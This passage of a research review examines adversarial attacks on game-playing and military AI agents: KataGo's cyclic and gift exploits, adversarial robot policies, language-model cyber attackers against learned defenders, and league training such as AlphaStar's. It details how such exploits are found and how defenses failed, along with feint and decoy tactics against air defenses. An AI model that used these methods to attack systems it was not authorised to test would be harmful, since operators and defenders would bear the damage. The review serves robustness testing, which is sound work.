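These results are good evidence that self-play can produce bluffs that a top human cannot reliably see through. They also suggest that Ataraxos was somewhat inventive. Players told the researchers that it used certain bluffs less than people do and others that people consider far too risky, and that the way it moved its pieces made them hard to identify. It also put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do. These are impressions, and nobody counted the bluffs. Twenty games against one champion also test for weaknesses much less thoroughly than training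 an opponent for millions of games would.

Generals.io, the strategy game in which Straka and colleagues' agent beat the two strongest humans, is closer to a battlefield. Each player sees only the cells next to its own territory, so a feint toward one flank can hide an attack on the other. Straka and colleagues found that part of the agent's network seems to track the enemy's hidden base. After first contact but before the agent had seen the base, that part pointed to within one patch of the correct location on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing. The agent therefore appears to form something like a belief about what it cannot see. This measurement does not show whether it also tries to plant false beliefs in its opponent.

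### Learning to exploit weak play

An equilibrium bluffer is hard to beat, but it can win less than it could from a weak opponent. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always passes at first and folds every 2 to a bet. A second player who bluffs at the equilibrium rate wins 1/18 of a unit per hand, exactly as much as against perfect play. One who bluffs with every 1 wins 1/6 per hand, three times as much. But if the first player notices and starts calling with every 2, the constant bluffer loses 1/6 per hand.

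Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent to make this kind of adjustment. One part of its network processes the current hand, and another processes all earlier hands against the same opponent. The agent trained against strong past versions of itself, a broader set of older versions, and hand-written players with flaws such as excessive aggression or caution. In Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from the flawed players, while an agent trained only against strong past versions won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. It also did better in Leduc against flawed players it had never met, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents.

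A red force with this ability could learn the habits of an air defense over a series of raids. But a real defender who was losing would change those habits, which the flawed players in the experiment never did. The red force might also have too few encounters to learn from, since an air defense may face only a few raids before its operators change something, while a poker session can run to thousands of hands. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm wrote that methods for exploiting an opponent needed too many examples to match human ability outside small games. AlphaExploitem was tested only in small games, so its results do not show that this has changed.

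### From bluffing to military deception

The US Office of Naval Research helped fund Ataraxos, Zewe names military maneuvers as a possible use, and Sandholm's company Strategy Robot has built a player for wargames. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to be practical where "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed." To model deception, a simulator must also accurately represent the payoffs and what the enemy will believe.

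Small changes in payoffs can remove bluffing altogether. Suppose the bet in Kuhn poker is two units while the ante stays at one. A player who bluffs with a 1 will then, at best, win 1 unit when the opponent folds a 2 and lose 3 when the opponent calls with a 3:

½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1

Passing also loses 1, so the bluff gains nothing even against an opponent who always folds a 2. In Kuhn's solution for bets of this size or larger, the second player bets only with a 3 and the game is even. In poker the chips determine the payoffs, but in a military test someone has to decide how to weigh a wasted interceptor against a damaged radar, and the two sides may value them differently. A red force may therefore use decoys constantly under one analyst's scoring and never under another's, even against the same blue force.

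The bigger difference is in what each side believes. Poker players know the deck, see every bet correctly and, at equilibrium, draw the right conclusions from it. Feints often work because the enemy draws the wrong conclusions. Suppose a feint has no direct effect on either side's forces, such as a false radio message about where red will attack. In a zero-sum game, blue can ignore the message, so sending it cannot improve red's result against an equilibrium blue. A solver would therefore give the message no value. A human commander who expects an attack there might believe it and move half the defense.

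An autonomous blue has similar weaknesses. A false radar signature may fool its software because the training data contained nothing like it, and its targeting rule may always favor the nearest object. A red trained against that blue can find these weaknesses if the simulator models the sensors well. If the simulator's designer assumes that blue mistakes a decoy for an armed drone 80% of the time when the true figure is 10%, red will learn to rely on decoys, and its wins will result from the simulator's error.

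The US Army Research Laboratory has begun to build a test environment for these problems. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) presents ARL Battlespace, a game for two teams with one board for land and another for air. The players control soldiers, tanks, trucks and airplanes that see only one square around them. A team wins by capturing the enemy's flags or by destroying its ground units, depending on the version. Hung and colleagues argue that the usual game-theory methods are hard to apply to war because it is hard to value each outcome, it is hard to tell which decision earned a reward, and several allies and enemies may act at once.

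In one proposed scenario, soldiers fire missiles through the left of two gaps in a wall so that the enemy expects an attack there, and tanks then go through the right one. In another, a cyberattack adds fake tanks to the enemy's picture near where real missiles are landing. Hung and colleagues suggest that the real missiles and fake tanks would reinforce each other as evidence, while fake missiles might reveal the deception. They also expect the effect to vary with the commander's biases and position. A poker solver's calculation includes no such judgment, because a bet looks the same to every player.

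The project did not test these scenarios. In its pilot experiment, five people played 20 games in pairs against two agents that moved at random. The researchers counted how often the people chose each action and built simple agents that chose actions with similar frequencies. The best of these beat random agents in 89.4% of games when the goal was to capture flags and in 82.3% when it was to destroy units. This shows that the agents gained something useful from human play, but it is not evidence about deception, because a random agent's moves do not depend on what it observes and so it cannot be misled.

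Defenders of solvers can reply that an equilibrium bluffer need not resemble a human enemy, because it represents a worst case. A blue trained to play at equilibrium is protected against every deceiver the game allows, and its designers need no theory of the opponent's psychology. In Kuhn poker, a first player who always passes at first and calls with a 2 a third of the time loses no more than 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, however the second player bluffs. This is a strong argument for designers who want a defense that holds up against unfamiliar deceivers, as long as the model includes the deceiver's moves, the sensors' errors and the right payoffs. It is a weaker argument for testing a finished blue against an equilibrium red, because such a red would miss a flaw like the timid player's in Kuhn poker.

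## Experiments in which weak opponents beat strong AI agents

To find flaws like the timid poker player's, researchers freeze an agent so that it stops learning, then train a new opponent only to beat it. They call the frozen agent the victim, and it has the same role as blue in a military test. The new opponent is often an adversarial policy, which beats the agent it trained against but plays badly against almost any other opponent.

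### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to beat simulated humanoid robots that another team had trained through self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. In others, a kicker shoots at a goalkeeper, or two wrestlers try to make each other fall. Each new opponent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the robot it faced, and its training took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of each match, based only on whether it had won.

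The trained blocker drops into a contorted heap and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches, so unfamiliar behavior alone did not explain the runner's losses to the fallen blocker. The researchers also tested a blinded runner, replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the fallen blocker in 99% of matches, though it lost 78% of matches against a normal blocker, up from 47%. The runner was therefore physically able to get past a fallen body, and it had been losing because of how its policy responded to the blocker's observed position.

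The attack worked less well when the opponent had less freedom. A wrestler who falls loses at once, so the trained wrestler knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others it won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack was much weaker against four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of what the victim observes. The comparison involves only two kinds of body, but if the pattern holds more widely, swarms are a concern. In Palmas's simulated attack, red controls fifty drones, whose positions alone take 150 numbers to describe.

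Retraining the runner against the fallen blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A second blocker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one had. It obstructed the runner by lying where the runner would trip over it.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

These robots were clumsy compared with people, so their flaws might have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo plays about as well as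 a top-100 European player without search, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

The adversary began with a random network and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so it first played an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Later it faced versions that searched more. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

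Wang and colleagues also had to change the tree search. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Their search instead used KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn. It could therefore choose a move that loses to the correct reply but wins against the reply KataGo usually gives, which an ordinary search would reject. The version that produced the main results sampled KataGo's replies from its network without simulating KataGo's search. A more exact version simulated that search at every step, which multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

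The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The adversary surrounded one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed in turn, and KataGo got no points under the computer rules for territory that still contained enemy stones. Human players normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, and under that practice KataGo would have won easily.

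Getting KataGo to pass too early exploits a real weakness under the rules it trained on, but the trick would not work under the way people usually score. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A military equivalent would be a red force that wins because the simulation counts a zone as lost whenever a single disabled drone is lying in it.

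Training against this repaired KataGo produced a different attack, the cyclic trick. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, whereas a human player would have saved the ring.

Training the cyclic adversary took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but more search did not solve the problem. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

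The cyclic adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not been trained against. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy by hand on a public server against a highly ranked KataGo program that the team did not run. The expert won more than 90% of the games, and even won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs.

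### Three defenses and how they failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

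In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. A KataGo from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much of the special training, never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defense, the adversary won up to 92% of games. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw, using what is now called the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture.

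The second defense was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo won most of its games against each of the eight earlier adversaries. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much computing as the defended program had used. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race did make KataGo harder to beat with little computing. The adversary from the last round, which had used 26% as much computing as the defended program, did better at high visit counts.

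The third defense used a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might misjudge large rings because it processes the board in small neighborhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained cyclic adversary also beat it.

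| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, new attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
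| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. A comment in a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* offers the plausible explanation that rings are rare in self-play, so the network never learns to judge them well and has many separate flaws. Each adversary would then find and exploit only one or two of these flaws, which would explain why repairs worked against known attackers but failed against new ones.

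A match in July 2026 helps to show how much the cyclic trick helps a human player. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The program had 20 seconds per move and Shin had five hours. Shin thus won narrowly using ordinary skill and a two-stone advantage, while the expert who used the cyclic trick against an earlier KataGo could give the program nine stones and still win.

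In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even when they give the program a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his explanation that people learned the method from weak AI programs built to attack strong ones. Ke gave no win rates, so his remark is weak evidence about the current KataGo, but it suggests that the method has spread among strong players.

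### Other agents, from cyber defense to driving

Automated cyber defenders are closer than Go programs to the systems that militaries test. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against five learned defenders in two simulated computer networks, CAGE 4 and CyberWheel. A small language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a strategy. A second model turns the strategy into a program, which then runs against the frozen defender. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model according to how far the attack got.

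CAGE 4 penalizes defenders with negative scores for disruption to the network. One defender scored −202 against the simulator's scripted attacker and −2,084 against the trained one. The four defenders' penalties grew by an average of 628%. In CyberWheel, the defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36.

The scripted attacker was a weak baseline, though. Even without special training, the same language model worsened the CAGE 4 scores by 183% on average, counting only attack programs that ran without fatal errors. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worsened them by just 36% on average, but in CyberWheel it did slightly more damage than the language model, lowering the score to −66. The results are therefore strong evidence that scripted attackers make these defenders look too good, but weaker evidence that the defenders have specific blind spots like KataGo's, because a generally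 better attacker would also have lowered the scores.

The language model also learned to give up on a computer after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. It had access only to information an attacker could observe, but the tactic may not work outside the simulator if real decoys are harder to recognize than CyberWheel's.

An attacker may not need to fight the victim. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained bystanders that share a battlefield or a road with the victim but take no part in its task. The bystanders earned more reward when the victim suffered damage or fell behind. They cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios.

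Some of the effect in traffic may be obstruction, since one car can delay another without confusing its software. Blinding the victim to the bystanders, as Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner, would help to distinguish obstruction from confusion. In either case, a test with only red and blue forces would miss an enemy who uses apparently civilian drones in this way.

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that deletes some of the victim's legal moves. In the largest of several versions of Leduc poker, the victim lost 0.09 units per hand with all its moves available and 0.63 when moves were removed at random. It lost 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which moves to remove, 4.8 times as much as with random removal. The attacker concentrated on decisions that came up often and mattered most. In a grid game where many positions were about equally important, the ratio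 of those two losses was only 1.4. By analogy, testers who switch off an air defense's radars and data links at random may badly underestimate an enemy who can choose which ones to jam and when.

### Narrow exploits as test results

The cyclic attack is a clear case of a blue weakness. Go played on a computer is the real game, so the adversary has no gap between simulator and world to exploit, and people have repeated the attack against programs on public servers. The fallen blocker is a less complete case because the robots exist only in simulation. The blinded runner's success shows that the policy was at fault, but a physical robot would have different sensors and might react differently.

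Testers can use these checks when a machine-played red force defeats blue with an odd tactic. If blue does better when it cannot see red, as the runner did, blue's reaction to red is probably at fault. If red loses to a simple scripted defense, as the Go adversaries lose to amateurs, red has probably found a flaw in this particular blue agent rather than a generally good plan. Neither check rules out an error in the simulated sensors.

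A narrow exploit can be a valuable finding even if no enemy has thought of it. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before the adversaries did. An expert could then learn the cyclic attack from game records. A red force required to play sensibly might never have found that attack, which is a drawback of making machine opponents more humanlike.

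The experiments also show that red's failure to win is weak evidence that blue is robust. In the arms race, the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions they trained against. The adversary from round nine, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had failed because they got stuck in training. A tester who looked only at the earlier rounds might have wrongly concluded that the defense was working. Testers should therefore train several red forces from different starting points, repeat this after every repair to blue, and report how much computing red used.

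### The access an attacker needs

Gleave and colleagues' opponents could play against the victim without limit but had no access to its internals. Wang and colleagues could also run KataGo's network on any position, and their series of increasingly strong practice opponents relied on old versions that KataGo's developer had published. In both cases the victim stayed fixed. Gleave and colleagues argue that this is realistic for safety-critical systems, since engineers normally validate and then freeze them. An exploit would then keep working until the next update.

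An enemy who captured an air defense system would still have to simulate its sensors and weapons well enough to practice against it. Peng and colleagues' bystander agents did not need access to the victim's reward or a complete view of the battlefield, but they still trained for about two million matches on one StarCraft map. Kujur's attacker needed even more power because it worked by altering the victim's options directly. In a smaller version of Leduc poker, the victim lost 2.30 units per hand when the attacker could see its private card, 1.71 when the attacker had only public information, and 0.98 when options were removed at random.

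An enemy without a copy of blue could build a substitute, find an exploit against it, and hope that the exploit transfers. The cyclic adversary's win rates of 3.5% and 6.1% against unfamiliar programs suggest that exploits usually transfer poorly when used unchanged. An enemy might accept those odds for an attack it can repeat many times with cheap drones, but not for one that risks scarce aircraft. The human expert's success is more worrying for blue, because someone who understands why an exploit works can adapt it to a system they have never been able to study. The danger is greatest when a military system uses a public model or a well-known training method, because an enemy can look for weaknesses in the public version first.

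Testers have better access to blue than most enemies would, and they should use all of it when searching for flaws. They can then judge how urgent a flaw is by repeating the attack under tighter limits, for example with red trained only on a substitute for blue, or with a person who has read a one-page description of the attack.

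## Experiments with leagues and populations of opponents

An opponent trained to beat one frozen blue agent tends to find one or two flaws and exploit them repeatedly. Designers use a league, which is a maintained pool of differing opponents, to expose an agent to more kinds of attack during training or to find more kinds of flaws in a test.

### What a single training partner leaves out

An agent that trains with the same partners learns what those partners do. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four simulated racing drones together. The four almost never collided, because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself instead, the drones completed only about 60% of the course on average, because they had learned where their partners would be rather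 than how to avoid another drone.

In self-play, the opponent changes as the agent improves, so the agent stops meeting old opponents and can forget how to beat them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a further problem in StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight with only a partial view of the map. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so training concentrates on those, and the neglected ones look worse and worse because the agent never practices them. Similarly, a red force in Palmas's drone simulator might never learn to feint well, because its first clumsy feints would lose to a simple massed attack.

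### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, is the best-known attempt to fill these gaps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how networks were first trained to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents with three different roles then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days, during which the researchers added almost 900 frozen copies of them to the league.

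**Main agents** are trained to beat all opponents. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen members of the league. The other 15% are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.

**Main exploiters** train against the current main agents to find their flaws. An exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of these games first trains against earlier versions of the main agents. Once an exploiter beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reaches its time limit, the league saves a copy and restarts the exploiter from the network that imitates people.

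**League exploiters** train against all frozen members of the league to find strategies that no member can beat. Each time a copy of an exploiter is saved, the exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset.

An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. It resembles the adversaries that beat KataGo, except that its victim keeps training and can learn to counter it.

The league also has to decide which frozen opponent an agent should face next. Ordinary fictitious self-play gives every past opponent the same chance, which wastes games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play, which favors difficult opponents. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, then

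chance of drawing that opponent = (1 − x)^p ÷ [sum of (1 − x)^p over all candidates]

A larger p concentrates the draw on the hardest opponents. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use p = 2. With four past opponents, the draw could look like this:

| Opponent | Agent's win rate, x | (1 − x)² | Chance of drawing it | Chance if the weight is x(1 − x) |
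|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 0.04 | 4% | 28% |
| C | 50% | 0.25 | 27% | 44% |
| D | 20% | 0.64 | 69% | 28% |

The weights add up to 0.93, so the chance of drawing D is 0.64 ÷ 0.93, or 69%. The agent never plays A, but the league keeps re-estimating the win rates, so A can be drawn again if the agent starts losing to it. An opponent that wins nearly every game may be too strong to learn from, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use the weights in the last column, which favor even matches.

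Training against a pool of past policies needs some changes for military use. Gavin and Bronz's drones chase an intruder and try to catch it in a net. The two sides have different goals, so each has its own pool. Drones can also crash on their own. Gavin and Bronz count an intruder that crashes as beaten, so the pursuers spend little time training against policies that often crash.

### What each part of the league contributed

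Vinyals and colleagues retrained the system with parts removed, using one map, one matchup and a shorter training run. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On their scale, the total gain of 284 points means winning about two games in three. They also compared whole leagues, with each league playing its equilibrium mix of members. On this measure, the score rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62% as the two types of exploiter were added.

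These ratings may favor the full league somewhat because the test opponents included 40 agents from an earlier full league. The gains are still large, and the comparison of leagues suggests that exploiters make the whole population harder to exploit.

A second experiment shows that a rating can miss forgetting. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and prioritized draws. But the self-play agent won an average of only 46% of its games against the past version it found hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the mixture.

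Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. The rating was 1,540 with all of the human data and 149 without any. The agents started from networks trained on recordings of human games, and a penalty kept them close to human play. The main agents also earned extra reward for following opening strategies sampled from human games. Much of the league's variety therefore came from people. A tester who has no recordings of how an enemy uses drone swarms should not expect a league to produce the same variety.

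Copying AlphaStar's league structure doesn't guarantee variety either. *TStarBot-X* (2020) built a similar league with one main agent and four exploiters, but generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The agent improved, but the league's strategies stayed similar over five days of training. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave exploiters specific goals, which AlphaStar's exploiters lacked, and they became much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

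### Leagues in air combat and drone racing

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divided simulated dogfighting into two levels. Separate low-level policies fly the aircraft to attack, gain a good position or escape, and a commander policy decides which one each aircraft should use. The low-level policies trained first against simple opponents, then against themselves, and finally in a league, against randomly chosen policies from the self-play stage.

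In one-on-one fights, the attack policy from the league stage beat its predecessor from the self-play stage. It won 64% and lost 15% of fights with an F-16, and won 56% and lost 19% with the slower A-4; the rest were draws. However, the newer policy had trained for longer, and its predecessor was one of the opponents it had practiced against, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from varied opponents and how much from extra practice. The commander won 90% of three-against-three battles and 83% of ten-against-ten battles, but its enemies were also the project's own low-level policies, mixed in new proportions.

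*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search in simulated missile combat between pairs of aircraft that start far beyond visual range. Every 20 training battles, the method makes five altered copies of the main network and tests each in ten battles. If the best copy is clearly better, the method moves the main network partway toward it. The main network and its copies face opponents from a shared pool of at most 50 policies, and the opponents get harder as training proceeds.

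The finished agent won about 90% of its training battles and beat agents trained with four other learning methods in matches of 1,000 battles each. Those agents had trained against the same opponents, so the matches test the learning method more than the pool. A version trained against opponents of fixed difficulty also won often, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting to one strategy.

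A more serious limitation for testing is that a policy enters the pool only if it beats one rule-based agent in more than half of their battles. The same win rate serves as its difficulty score. An opponent that beats blue but loses to the rule-based agent is therefore excluded. The Go adversaries, which beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, would fail a similar entry test.

The cleanest comparison comes from the racing study, in which Geles and colleagues trained two agents. The first faced its own past versions 75% of the time and a fixed league of 20 policies the other 25%. The second faced only its own past versions. Four of the league's policies had trained alone and flew as if no other drone existed. The other 16 came from the group of drones that had learned to avoid only each other.

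In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the self-play agent completed about 80% of the course on average. The league agent completed more and flew faster, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap against 5.06. Its advantage grew in races with more drones than it had trained with, although with eight drones it completed only 56% of the course. Geles and colleagues think that self-play alone gives an agent too little experience of reckless opponents. That is plausible, because an agent that learns to avoid crashes will soon have few reckless past versions of itself to practice against. Reckless policies that trained alone won the most simulated races, so designers who care only about winning might prefer them. A league is more useful for training an agent that has to survive.

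### Top-level play without a league

Some of the evidence against leagues comes from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), which reports 7,000 training runs in five games with hidden information, including versions of liar's dice and tic-tac-toe. These games have millions of decision situations but are small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses. Methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization did not outperform well-tuned self-play, in which an ordinary learning algorithm trains against itself. Because the experiments measured exploitability directly, they are strong evidence that designers should try simple self-play before building a league. They did not cover games with very long sequences of moves, where the main difficulty may be finding a strategy at all.

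The Generals.io agent, which plays a larger game, trained by plain self-play without human data. Straka and colleagues put one fixed version on the public ladder for two months, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. The deployed network does retain something from earlier versions, because it averages the weights from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues suggest that this helps it retain effective responses to opponents it no longer meets. After the early part of training, the averaged network rated about 65 points above the latest unaveraged one.

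A top rank still doesn't show that the agent is hard to exploit, because a rating averages over the people who happened to play. Suppose one more player had discovered a trick that always beats the agent and used it in ten extra games. The agent's win rate would have fallen only from 82.5% to 81.8%, even though its exploitability would be at its maximum.

The ladder results are some evidence that no easy trick beats the agent, since it won most of its games against every opponent it met at least ten times, including one it met about 250 times. But people had played KataGo for years without finding the cyclic attack. Head-to-head results can fail to reveal such a flaw, yet researchers usually rely on them when a game is too large to fit in memory, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

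### Measuring diversity

Researchers measure the variety of a league mainly by comparing its members' behavior or their results. Vinyals and colleagues compared behavior by counting how many units of each type the agents built, and found that exploiters moved quickly through different army compositions while main agents changed more slowly. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares results using population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best mixture the members can form, so a league scores well if its members make up for one another's weaknesses.

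Neither measure shows whether a league covers what an enemy might do. Counting behaviors can overstate a league's variety, because fifty different flight paths may all lead to the same massed attack. Measures based on results can miss important differences. Suppose that attacks from the north and south do equally well against every simulated defense, but the real radar has a blind spot to the north that the simulator leaves out. The two attacks would look like duplicates if judged only by results, and a designer might delete the northern one.

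Testers could list the tactics that matter for the system, such as decoys, staggered arrivals and attacks on sensors, and check whether at least one league member uses each competently. Quality-diversity search automates part of this by keeping the best solution it finds for each kind of behavior, but someone still has to choose which kinds of behavior to include.

### Errors that a whole league shares

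Members of a league usually train in the same simulator, with the same available moves and similar rewards. If a tactic works only because of a simulator error, many members may learn it, so its being common in the league is not evidence that it would work outside the simulator.

The gun in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulator illustrates the risk. In each time step of a hundredth of a second, it has an 80% chance of destroying an aircraft inside a cone 3.5 kilometers long and 8 degrees wide. An aircraft that stays in the cone for three steps has a 0.2³, or less than 1%, chance of surviving. A real shell takes several seconds to fly 3.5 kilometers, so a pilot who points the nose at an enemy for an instant would usually miss. Every policy in this league has practiced with the unrealistic gun, so adding more policies would not correct the error.

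Opponents can also learn to exploit boundaries that both sides share. Gavin and Bronz's evader learned to stay close to the arena walls because the pursuers avoided flying out of bounds. A drone over open country has no such walls. Gavin and Bronz then penalized the evader for approaching the walls, which removed the tactic but also kept the evader in the middle of the arena.

This problem does not arise in StarCraft or Generals.io because the agent has to master the game itself. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in their simulator, and every position matched the original game's. A simulation of a war that has not happened cannot be checked this way because there is no record to compare it with. Designers can reduce the shared error by training some members in a second simulator built by a different team, although both teams may have made the same assumptions.

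### Held-out opponents

A held-out opponent is one that had no part in training the agent or in choosing between versions of it. If the agent does well against its league but badly against held-out opponents, it has learned tactics specific to the opponents in the league. Held-out opponents built by a different team or with a different method make the test more demanding.

| Study | Opponents in the final tests | New to the agent? |
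|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues | 17 separately trained strategies, and people online | Yes |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | The project's own low-level policies | No |
| Li and colleagues | Agents from four other learning methods | Yes, but trained on the same opponent pool |
| Geles and colleagues | Policies from five training methods, and a human champion | Partly for the policies, yes for the champion |
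| Straka and colleagues | People and other programs online | Yes |

The racing agent's hardest test of this kind was against the human champion, with real drones. In five one-on-one races, the agent completed the whole course every time, while the champion completed 53% of it on average. In four races between the champion and three copies of the agent, the copies completed 92% on average and the champion 58%. However, the champion was trying to win and had no particular reason to search for a flaw in the agent. The self-play agent did not race the champion, so the real races don't show how much of the success came from the league.

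AlphaStar's 17 held-out strategies each followed a hand-picked plan, such as building flying units early. The main agents did better against them as training went on, which is good evidence that they were learning more than how to beat the opponents in their league. But 17 is a small sample. Even an agent that beat all 17 strategies drawn at random from a larger set could still lose to up to about 16% of that set, at the 95% confidence level.

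An agent can also cope with a held-out strategy when a machine plays it but lose when a person does. One of the 17 held-out strategies was the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun towers near the enemy's base at the start of the game. In some of AlphaStar's published online games, expert players beat it easily with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush.

None of the five studies trained a new opponent against the finished agent. AlphaStar's main exploiters came closest, and their results got worse over the 44 days, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But each exploiter had limited training, and an exploiter can fail because its own training got stuck, as happened to several adversaries in the KataGo arms race. For a blue system trained against a league, testers would need both held-out opponents, to see whether its skill carries over to unfamiliar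 tactics, and new opponents trained against the frozen system, to look for flaws that the league did not expose.

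## Evolved red forces in combat simulations

Military analysts were evolving red forces years before AlphaStar's league, using evolutionary search on deliberately crude combat models that can simulate thousands of battles in a day. The early studies looked for a single plan that would defeat one fixed blue force. Newer methods keep many different plans, for much the same reason that a league keeps many opponents.

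### Simple agents and Project Albert

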